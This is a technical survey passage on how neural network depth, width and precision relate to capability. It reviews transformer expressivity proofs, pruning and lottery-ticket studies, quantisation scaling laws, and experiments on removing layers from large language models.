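*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that a transformer with $k$ layers can recognise strings of the letters *a* and *b* that start with *a* and have exactly $k$ runs. A run is a block of one repeated letter, so *aaabbaab* has four. The paper also proves that no transformer with $k - 1$ layers can do this for strings of every length, however wide the transformer is. The proof covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, except in the sums inside attention.

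In these transformers, a layer can count how many earlier positions have some property, and that property can depend on counts from the layer below. A single layer can count the a's and b's but generally can't detect their order, so it can't distinguish two strings that differ only in the order of their middle letters. Each extra layer adds another level of counting, which lets the transformer handle one more run of the same letter.

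Yang and colleagues also trained transformers on a slightly easier version, which in theory takes two fewer layers. The network reads a string with a known number of runs and marks the positions where the last run has begun. The training strings had 201–250 letters and the test strings had up to 400. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

| Runs | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer too few | Accuracy with enough layers |
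|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The theory predicts the results well, though training became less reliable with 12 runs. The proof only rules out a network that is right on every string, so the 75% and 77% accuracies don't contradict it. They suggest that a student one layer short could be right most of the time on strings of moderate length.

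For some other problems, the number of layers needs to grow only slowly with the length of the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies tasks that require tracking something as it changes. For example, someone might keep rearranging five cups in a row, and the network has to report their order after each move. About $4\log_2 n$ layers are enough for $n$ moves, because the network can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. With a fixed number of layers, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in $n$, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) likewise finds that more width gives a network more space for intermediate values but doesn't allow fundamentally more powerful computations.

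Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of moves. They recorded the last position at which each network was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit the formula

$$\text{layers} = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

so about five more layers doubled the length that a network could handle. By this formula, a network with six layers can follow about 23 moves and one with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of six-layer networks added only about seven moves. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to follow 310 moves. Nobody should trust an extrapolation that long, but within the range they tested, depth was clearly much more useful than width.

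These limits on fixed depth rest on an unproved conjecture. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without such assumptions. The task is a chain of $L$ lookups, where the result of each lookup determines where to look next. An $L$-layer transformer of the kind used in language models needs a size that grows as a power of the input length $n$ to do this task, while one with $L + 1$ layers needs a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$. Size here means the number of attention heads times their dimension times the numerical precision in bits.

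This is a major theoretical advance, but the theorem rules out a transformer only if its size is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. With two layers and a million tokens, that limit is $1{,}000{,}000^{1/256}$, or about 1.06, and every real transformer is larger. There is still no general proof that simpler chains of facts, such as naming the employer of someone's sister, need more layers as they get longer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports evidence that they do, but notes that proving it remains difficult.

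A language model can also avoid the limit by writing down intermediate results, because it runs all of its layers again for each new token. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can complete the chain of lookups if it writes out each step. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general way around fixed depth. A shallow student that writes out its reasoning may therefore solve problems that it couldn't solve in a single pass, though it must produce more tokens.

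*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies how depth helps a network that writes out its steps. The network receives a list of one-way connections between $N$ points and has to find a route by moving forward, keeping track of where it has been and turning back at dead ends. In the worst case, a one-layer network needs a size at least proportional to $N^2$, but a two-layer network needs only about $N \log N$. Each connection appears in the input as a starting point followed by an end point. The first layer can copy each starting point into the position of its end point, and the second can then look up the connections that leave the current point. Further layers let the network look ahead before choosing a direction. With $k \ge 3$ layers it can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten.

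Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer network, given carefully chosen examples and idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that a deeper transformer can be trained to do a task that requires its depth. So some functions that need depth can be learned, and both proofs depend on the choice of training data.

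### Applying the proofs to one trained network

Universal approximation applies to practically every trained network, as long as its function is continuous and its inputs stay within a bounded range. It applies whether a teacher needs all of its layers or would work as well with dozens fewer, so it is not evidence that the teacher has redundant layers.

A depth separation applies to a particular network only if that network computes a function that shallow networks can't. Having many layers doesn't establish this, because a hundred-layer network can have weights that make its output a straight line. For ReLU networks, though, counting bends gives a lower bound on the size of an exact shallow copy. If one of the teacher's logits bends 5,000 times as the input moves in a straight line from one photograph to another, no network with one hidden layer of fewer than 5,000 ReLU units can copy the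 teacher exactly. But many of the bends may be so slight that a much smaller student could have high fidelity without reproducing them.

The transformer proofs are about whole tasks, so they apply to a trained network only to the extent that it has learned the task. If a six-layer teacher marks eight runs correctly on strings of any length, no five-layer transformer of the kind Yang and colleagues analyse can copy it perfectly. If the teacher is reliable only up to 400 letters, the proof does not rule out such a copy.

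For a specific teacher, a successful student is usually more informative than any of these theorems, because it shows that a network of its size is enough for the test inputs. The theorems are most useful for judging failures. If a shallow student fails at a task that provably needs more layers, better training won't fix it. But when it fails at recognising photographs, no proof comes close to settling whether the cause is depth or training.

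Proving that a shallow network could replace a certain teacher network, or successfully training a student to imitate it, wouldn't show that any particular weight or layer could be deleted from the teacher.

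## Removing and predicting weights in trained networks

To find out which weights a trained network can spare, researchers alter the network itself and measure how much worse it gets.

### Three ways to shrink a weight matrix

Suppose that a layer has 2,000 inputs and 2,000 units. Its weights form a matrix with 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million entries, which take up 8 megabytes at 16 bits each. Three different operations can reduce this to about 2 megabytes:

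- Pruning sets three quarters of the weights to zero and stores only the other million, plus a record of their positions.
- Low-rank replacement swaps the matrix for the product of a 2,000 × 250 matrix and a 250 × 2,000 matrix. Each has 500,000 entries, which makes 1 million in total. The width of the narrow side, 250, is called the rank.
- Quantisation keeps all 4 million weights but rounds each one to one of 16 values, so that 4 bits are enough to store it.

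A matrix that can be heavily pruned may not be suited to low-rank replacement, and vice versa. The 2,000 by 2,000 identity matrix, which copies every input to the matching output, has only 2,000 nonzero entries, so pruning can remove 99.95% of its entries with no effect. But replacing it with a matrix of rank 250 would lose most of the information, because such a matrix can preserve only 250 independent combinations of the 2,000 inputs. If every entry is 1 instead, deleting any entry changes the output, yet the matrix has rank 1 and can be reproduced exactly from 4,000 numbers. Calling a network "90% redundant" therefore means little unless you specify the operation.

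### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest rule is to delete the weights closest to zero. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed a better one. They ranked weights by saliency, an estimate of how much deleting each one would raise the training error. At the end of training, the error no longer falls when a weight moves slightly in either direction, so the rise depends mainly on how sharply the error curves:

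$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2$$

Here $u_k$ is the weight and $h_{kk}$ is the curvature, the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.125, so the larger weight is safer to delete.

Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read digits from postal codes. The formula predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions. After that its predictions were too low, partly because it adds up the effects of separate deletions and so leaves out cases where either of two weights can be deleted but not both. With retraining, they deleted about 1,500 weights (60%) and performance hardly changed. *Optimal Brain Damage* also describes removing a whole layer from an earlier network, which halved its number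 of weights. This clearly changed the network's outputs, since the squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by half on the test images, but the network classified slightly more test images correctly.

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) returned to the simple rule of deleting small weights, but applied it to much larger networks and retrained them repeatedly. Without losing accuracy, they cut AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million.

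Much of this depended on retraining. Han and colleagues could delete about half of AlexNet's weights without retraining before accuracy began to fall, and eight ninths with retraining. So the trained network did not need roughly half of its weights, and it could lose another 39% only because retraining adjusted the ones that remained. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

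The deleted weights were also concentrated in one part of the network. AlexNet's three fully connected layers held 59 million of its 61 million weights, and pruning left only about 10% of those. It left about 37% of the weights in the convolutional layers, and 84% in the first one. Convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic, so computation fell only threefold while the number of weights fell ninefold. AlexNet's redundancy was therefore largely a result of its design, and Han and colleagues note that GoogLeNet, a later network, did very well with simple averaging in place of fully connected layers.

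Redundancy also depends on the inputs. Han and colleagues found that pruning a network trained on MNIST removed more of the weights attached to pixels near the edges, because the digits are in the middle. Those weights would matter if someone wrote a digit in a corner.

*Deep Compression* (2015) combines pruning with quantisation. It prunes a network, groups the remaining weights, makes the weights in each group share one value and then stores the result in an efficient code. This shrank AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9 megabytes without loss of accuracy.

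### Predicting most of the weights from a few

Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, found a different kind of redundancy. In an image network, the weights that connect a first-layer unit to neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Given a few of these weights, Denil and colleagues could estimate the rest by a standard statistical method called kernel ridge regression:

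$$w = k_\alpha^\top (K_\alpha + \lambda I)^{-1} w_\alpha$$

Here $w_\alpha$ contains the known weights and $w$ contains all of them. $K_\alpha$ measures how close the known positions are to one another, $k_\alpha$ measures how close they are to every position, and $\lambda$ is a constant that limits overfitting. Each predicted weight is a combination of the known weights, and those at nearby pixels usually contribute more.

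They then trained networks in which only $w_\alpha$ could change and the formula filled in the other weights. This makes the weight matrix a product of two thinner matrices, one fixed and one learned. On CIFAR-10, learning only 25% of the weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. In the best case, the formula supplied more than 95% of a network's weights with no loss of accuracy. Learning both thin matrices, as Ba and Caruana did with their linear bottleneck, gave worse results than learning a full matrix. The fixed matrix helped because it encoded the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Units in deeper layers have no such spatial arrangement, so Denil and colleagues pretrained each layer and used the correlations between its units' outputs instead.

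Predictable weights can't necessarily be deleted. Setting the predicted 75% of weights to zero would leave the filters missing most of their values, and the network would probably fail. The result shows that not all the weights need to vary independently. Denil and colleagues did not first train all the weights freely and then compress them, so the result also bears on whether a smaller network could be trained without a large one. The same approach can also compress a finished network. Han and colleagues cite work by Denton and others that replaced trained weights with low-rank approximations and kept accuracy within 1% of the original.

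### Capacity that training fails to use

In *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, Dauphin and Bengio (2013) make an argument about training, although the title sounds like another claim that large networks contain idle weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 to 15,000 units on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each reduced to a list of standard visual features. They counted errors on the training images because a bigger network should at least fit those better.

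Dauphin and Bengio compared their networks with a baseline in which each extra unit memorises one misclassified image and so removes one error. Beyond about 5,000 units, each extra unit in the real networks removed less than one error. Even between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the number of errors removed per extra unit fell by a factor of ten. They blame gradient descent, which may work badly when many units affect one another. They didn't delete any weights, so the result doesn't show that any trained weight was unused.

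They tried only two learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and up to 300 passes through the data, so better training might have used more of the capacity, though that would support their argument. Ba and Caruana's speech networks also fit the argument, since increasing the number of hidden units from 8,000 to 400,000 helped only when the networks copied a teacher.

### Training the pruned network from scratch

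Pruning begins with a large trained network, so it can't show by itself whether the large network was necessary. In their lottery-ticket experiments, Frankle and Carbin found small subnetworks that trained well alone from their original starting weights. In one test on MNIST, they deleted a fifth of the remaining weights after each round of training. Accuracy rose until 13.5% of the weights were left, then fell, returning to its original level at 3.6%. When the subnetworks were given new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall at 21%. The weights in the successful subnetworks moved further during training than the other weights, so they hadn't just started near their final values.

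Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They mainly studied structured pruning, which removes whole units or filters and leaves a smaller ordinary network. They trained the pruned shapes from new random weights, with extra passes through the data because each pass took less computation. On ImageNet, a 34-layer ResNet scored 73.3% before pruning. One pruned version scored 72.6% after retraining, and the same shape trained from scratch scored 73.0%.

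Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is often useful for the network shape it finds rather than the weights it keeps. Pruning VGG networks showed which layers could be narrow, and networks built to that shape needed only a fifth as many weights to reach the same accuracy as networks with every layer narrowed equally. For ResNets, narrowing every layer equally often worked about as well.

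Training the large network first helped more when pruning removed individual weights. Liu and colleagues deleted 60% of the convolutional weights in a 50-layer ResNet and retrained it. The pruned network scored 76.1% on ImageNet, almost exactly the original score, while the same sparse network trained from scratch scored 74.9%.

They also repeated the lottery-ticket test on CIFAR-10 and found that the result depended on the learning rate. These are the accuracies after deleting 80% of the weights in one step:

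| Network | Initial learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

Liu and colleagues found that the original starting weights helped only at the lower learning rate, which gave worse networks overall. Frankle and Carbin accept that starting weights matter little when pruning removes up to 80% of VGG-19, a similar network. But when they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found subnetworks with as little as 1.5% of the weights that matched the full network. New random weights did much worse at such small sizes. The two teams therefore disagree less than it appears, because most of Liu and colleagues' networks still had more weights than they needed.

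Later work complicated both positions. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that structured pruning does beat training from scratch if the pruned network is retrained with a better learning-rate schedule. Liu and colleagues had followed the common practice of retraining at the lowest rate from the original training. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) argues that lottery tickets work because they train back to the same region of possible weights as the full network. If so, iterative magnitude pruning couldn't have found them without first training the full network.

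Two members of Liu and colleagues' team later studied the question in language models. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the 8-billion-weight design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion weights and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained the pruned designs from random weights, on either the last 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests.

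| Pruning method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron | Width | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Width | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Width | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Individual weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

Pruning was clearly better than training from scratch when both networks got only 50 billion tokens, but the advantage almost disappeared when pruning removed 81% of the weights. Xu and colleagues conclude that with all 250 billion tokens, training from scratch catches up with structured pruning but not with the removal of individual weights. Their averages only partly support this, because two of the three narrower pruned models in the table still beat training from scratch.

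Training the narrower designs from scratch also took only about 60% as much computation for the same number of tokens, because the pruned models' first 200 billion tokens went through a network with nearly twice as many weights. With equal computation, the models trained from scratch would probably have done better. Pruning is therefore a good shortcut for someone who already has the large model, but there is little evidence that someone without one has to train a large model first to get a good narrow one.

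### How far pruning goes in language models

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so the most common methods prune it in a single pass. They remove the weights that least affect each layer's output on some sample text. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) compares several such methods on a model that averaged 63.0% on seven tests before pruning. After SparseGPT removed half of the weights, the model scored 60.2%. With 60% removed, the best method listed scored 58.6%. With 80% removed, one of the methods that had previously been among the best scored 37.9%, close to the 36% or so expected from guessing.

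*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) puts the limit for single-pass pruning at around 70% of a model's weights, but reports that a slower, iterative method kept a model working with 90% removed. The 70% limit therefore comes from the single-pass methods rather than the models. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) found that smaller models in the Qwen3 family were harder to prune heavily, and its own method failed on them when 99% of their weights were removed.

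Deleting scattered weights often saves less than these percentages suggest. Xu and colleagues found that models with half of their weights set to zero ran no faster than the full model, because the hardware still multiplied by the zeros.

### Why the precision a network needs depends on training

Rounding moves every weight slightly, and the reasoning behind optimal brain damage also gives an estimate of the harm. If the allowed values are a distance $s$ apart and the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the average squared error is $s^2/12$. The loss therefore rises by about

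$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k h_{kk}\,\frac{s^2}{12} = \frac{s^2}{24}\sum_k h_{kk}$$

Removing one bit doubles $s$, which makes the rise about four times as large, as long as the rise stays small. The rise also depends on the total curvature at the point where training stopped, so two networks of the same size can tolerate different amounts of rounding.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how training changes this tolerance. They trained 465 language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million weights, and rounded them afterwards. For a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens and rounded to $P$ bits, the rise in loss fitted

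$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where $C$ and the three $\gamma$ terms are positive constants. The exponents on $D$ and $N$ were similar, so what matters is roughly the number of training tokens per weight. Doubling both the model and its data leaves the damage about the same, while doubling only the data increases it. Extra data also lowers the loss before rounding, but by less and less. Past some point, more training therefore makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on more data packs more information into the weights, which makes errors in them more harmful. This matters for current models because developers often train far beyond the roughly 20 tokens per weight that make the best use of a training budget. Llama-3-8B had about 2,000.

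A network trained with rounded weights from the start can adapt to them, but Kumar and colleagues found that it behaves as if it had fewer weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar rule to models with up to 3.9 billion weights. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) compared ordinary 16-bit models with BitNet models, whose weights can take only three values. The two kinds learned about equally well at first, but the BitNet models fell behind as training continued. The gap appeared later in models with 1.2 billion weights than in those with 120 million. This is consistent with the idea that coarse weights have enough capacity for what a network learns early on but not for everything it could learn later.

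Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of data is the main cause. They argue that earlier studies confused the effect of more data with the effect of lowering the learning rate, which developers usually do towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from rounding stayed nearly flat over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate fell. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a schedule that kept the rate constant until a final drop. The damage then grew more slowly with data in models with 70 million weights and didn't grow at all in models with 160 million.

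Measurements of curvature help to explain why rounding did more damage after the learning rate fell. The total curvature was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, as did the damage from rounding. Using higher learning rates or averaging the weights from several points in training reduced both the curvature and the damage.

Data per weight may still matter, especially in small models. But under either explanation, the number of weights alone doesn't determine how much precision a network can lose without getting much worse. SmolLM3 had 3 billion weights both before and after its learning rate fell, but over that period it became a better model and rounding its weights came to do much more damage.

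## Removing layers from large language models

Whole layers are the largest parts that researchers regularly delete from trained networks. Deleting them speeds up a network more reliably than setting scattered weights to zero. In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) deleted 40% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model ran 35% faster.

### Why a transformer can lose a layer

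In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, so if you delete a layer, the next one receives numbers it was never trained to handle. A transformer has residual connections instead. Each layer (meaning a whole block, with its attention step and small network) adds a correction to a running vector:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the running vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is the layer's correction. After $L$ layers, the vector is the original input plus all the corrections:

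$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Deleting a layer takes one term out of this sum. The next layer still gets a vector of the right kind, and if the deleted layer's correction was small, that vector is nearly the same as before.

Deleting a layer also changes the other terms, because each layer computes its correction from the vector that the earlier layers produced. Deleting an early layer therefore disturbs more layers than deleting a late one. For this reason, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) predicted in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that deep layers would be easier to remove.

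The disturbances also compound. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed three of the 24 layers in GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Removing each layer on its own raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17%, while removing all three at once raised it by 22.3%.

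### Choosing layers and repairing the damage

The cheapest way to choose layers is to run some text through the model and see how much each layer changes the running vector. Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the vector that enters a block of $n$ consecutive layers and the vector that leaves it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

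They averaged this distance over the last tokens of many texts and deleted the block with the smallest average. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored layers one at a time with Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine of the same angle. A layer that turns the vector by 36 degrees has an angular distance of 0.2 and a Block Influence of 0.19.

The more direct method is to delete each layer in turn and measure how much the loss rises. This takes more computation, but it doesn't assume that a small change to the vector is unimportant.

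After deleting a block of layers, Gromov and colleagues briefly trained the shortened model to repair the mismatch, a step they call healing. They rounded the weights to 4 bits, froze them and trained small low-rank additions on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Llama-2, one of the model families they studied, had been trained on over 2 trillion tokens, so healing used less than 0.02% as much text.

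In most of the models, the deep layers changed the vector least, except for the last layer, which changed it a lot. Gromov and colleagues found that deleting layers from the second-to-last backwards, then healing, worked nearly as well as using the measurements to choose which layers to delete. Men and colleagues traced the last layer's importance to its small network. In Llama-2-7B, deleting the last layer's attention step raised perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, while deleting its small network raised it to 12.35.

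### Which abilities survive

Both papers first appeared in March 2024. Gromov and colleagues tested models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four possible answers. As they deleted more layers, the scores stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

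Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B without any retraining. Its MMLU score fell from 55.0% to 54.7% in their results table, though their introduction gives the score after removal as 52.2%. The average over 11 multiple-choice tests fell from 58.5% to 53.6%, which they describe as keeping about 92% of the model's performance. That figure is too high, because a model can score well above zero by guessing. On one of the tests, both the full and shortened models scored 33%, which is what guessing among three answers would give.

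The same shortened model's score fell far more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which the model writes out its solution, dropping from 28.9% to 2.4%. Gromov and colleagues also found that removing any layers lowered GSM8K scores, even with healing.

Men and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that accumulate as the model writes. If each token in a 100-token solution has a 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, 37% of solutions are correct, but if the chance rises to 4%, fewer than 2% are. A version that skips the ten layers while reading the question but uses all 40 for every token it writes scored 26.9%, close to the full model's score. The ten layers are therefore almost unnecessary for reading these problems. This must have a limit, since Huang and colleagues' looped model did much worse when it read the question with half its usual steps.

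Accumulated errors probably don't fully explain the harm from removing layers. Gromov and colleagues found the same immediate harm on HellaSwag, where the model only has to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. They suggest that shallow layers store much of the knowledge needed for MMLU, and that deeper layers do more complicated computation.

An average loss can hide these failures. After healing, the loss on web text rose gradually as Gromov and colleagues removed layers, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text doesn't require knowing the answer to an exam question, so a model can lose the ability to answer such questions and still predict text fairly well.

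Healing also makes it harder to tell which layers were redundant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares removing layers chosen for their effect on accuracy, layers chosen by the similarity of their inputs and outputs, and layers chosen at random. The paper reports that with 25% of the layers removed, random choice did nearly as well as the other methods after healing. With 50% removed, the normalised average scores were 42.2% for choice by accuracy, 31.2% for choice by similarity and 20.5% for random choice. So for modest cuts, it hardly matters which layers are removed, provided that the rest can adapt, as AlexNet's remaining weights did.

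### Redundant by which test?

If some layers were unnecessary, any reasonable test should find the same ones. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* by choosing layers in two ways. One minimised perplexity on web text, and the other minimised a margin loss on commonsense questions, which depends on how much probability the model assigns to the right answer compared with wrong ones. Both methods scored each layer of Llama-3.1-8B by deleting it alone, then removed the 7 of 32 layers with the best scores. The table shows the results without healing.

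| Llama-3.1-8B | Full model | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by margin on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity on three text sets (lower is better) | 10.27 | 21.02 | 166.25 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 83.0% | 62.6% | 73.7% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 74.6% | 55.4% | 66.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.5% | 64.1% | 58.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.1% | 75.0% | 69.0% |
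| Average of six question sets | 75.9% | 59.3% | 62.5% |

Each method did better on the measure it had used. The second model's perplexity on ordinary text is nearly eight times the first's, but it answers slightly more questions correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the model, data set and objective together, and isn't a fixed property of the model.

The experiment can't separate the effects of data and objective because the two methods differed in both. The commonsense questions came from the training sets of several commonsense benchmarks, which gave the margin method an advantage on similar tests. Each result also comes from a single run. Changing the criterion had a modest effect, moving average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search procedure moved it by up to 7.5.

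Kim and colleagues used seven search procedures, all based on perplexity, to find the best seven layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. Together, the procedures chose 19 of the model's 36 layers, and no layer was on every list. Yet six of the seven shortened models had an average perplexity between 22.9 and 25.9. This suggests that the spare capacity is spread across many layers, and that the model can lose any one of several sets of layers, but not all of them at once.

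Even two similar-sounding tests can disagree about which layers to delete. Garcia measured how much a model's output changes when one layer's weights are copied over another's (replacement) and when two layers trade places (interchange). Garcia then used each test to choose three layers to delete from Qwen3-8B. Deleting the layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity by 10.2%. Deleting those chosen by replacement raised it by 48.1%, which was worse than deleting three layers at random (17.2%).

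Deleting the layers selected by the two tests raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity by 40.3% and 39.1%, while deleting random layers raised it by 40.4%. The best method measured perplexity after each deletion before choosing the next layer, and raised it by 28.3%. Block Influence raised it by 490% because it selected layers 2, 3 and 5. This is odd, since Men and colleagues' scores had pointed to middle and late layers in Llama-2. The difference could come from the model or from how Garcia computed the score.

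Moumen and colleagues found much more agreement in language models that receive speech through a separate encoder. They used angular distance to choose which blocks of layers to remove, and text and speech led to nearly the same choices. In Qwen2.5-7B, the choices made using speech recognition also worked for speech translation. With 32% of the layers removed and the model healed, French-to-English translation scored 36.1 BLEU whichever task had guided the choice, compared with 39.0 for the full model.

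These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' because Moumen and colleagues used the same similarity measure throughout. How much each layer changes the running vector seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, but the harm from deleting a layer varies more because it depends on what the model has to do afterwards. For example, when Moumen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with low-rank additions, its layers became more similar, but the share they could remove under the same limit on extra errors fell from 28.6% to 17.9%.

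### How models use their depth

Deleting a layer shows how well a model works without it, but not what the layer was doing. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined the internal computations of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, on mathematics problems. They found that the layers' corrections, relative to the size of the running vector, dropped fairly sharply around the middle of the model and stayed much smaller until the last few layers.

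When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the network, the later layers' corrections changed little. Skipping it for the earlier tokens in a text also had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. But these layers mattered about as much as earlier layers for predicting the next token. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the current prediction. This fits Men and colleagues' result well, since a layer that only refines the next-token prediction helps little while the model reads a question but considerably while it writes the answer.

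If models built up difficult answers step by step through their layers, they should use their deep layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this, either on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or on questions that combine several facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the running vectors of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the layers halfway up each model. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end. Many of the measurements used only ten problems, and the tests could have missed step-by-step computation.

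*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, December 2025) extended this work to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Effective depth is the layer at which a model switches from building up features to refining its prediction. One of the paper's measures is the cosine between each layer's correction and the running vector, which is negative when the layer erases something and positive when it strengthens what is already there. By this measure, the effective depth is the point where the average cosine turns from negative to positive.

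By this measure, the switch usually came 55–75% of the way through the network at every size. On competition mathematics, it came at the same layer as on HellaSwag in five of the 12 models and one to four layers later in the other seven. Versions of the models trained to write long chains of reasoning generally switched at about the same point as the others, although they are much better at hard problems. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models improve by reasoning over more tokens, not by computing more deeply for each one. The theoretical results also suggest writing out steps as the way around fixed depth.

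The exact percentages depend heavily on the measure. Two other measures tracked the layer at which the model's intermediate predictions start to resemble its final one. For the 32-billion-weight base model on HellaSwag, the three measures put the switch at layers 44, 61 and 62 out of 64, so the model uses about two thirds of its depth by one measure and nearly all of it by the other two. For one small model on GSM8K, one measure gave a depth of only two layers, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The finding that the proportion changes little with task difficulty is more convincing, because it holds for most models on all three measures.

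### Layers as noisy estimates

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that deeper models are better even if their layers mostly repeat similar work, because the layers act like an ensemble. In their account, each layer gives a rough version of the same correction, and the layers' errors partly cancel.

Suppose that the running vector needs a total correction of $\mu$, and that each of $\ell$ layers supplies $1/\ell$ of its own estimate, $\mu + \varepsilon_i$. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. The total is then $\mu$ plus the average error, and its expected squared error is

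$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\varepsilon_i\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\cdot \ell\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\ell}$$

because the products of different errors average to zero. Near its minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as $1/\ell$. Doubling the number of layers halves it.

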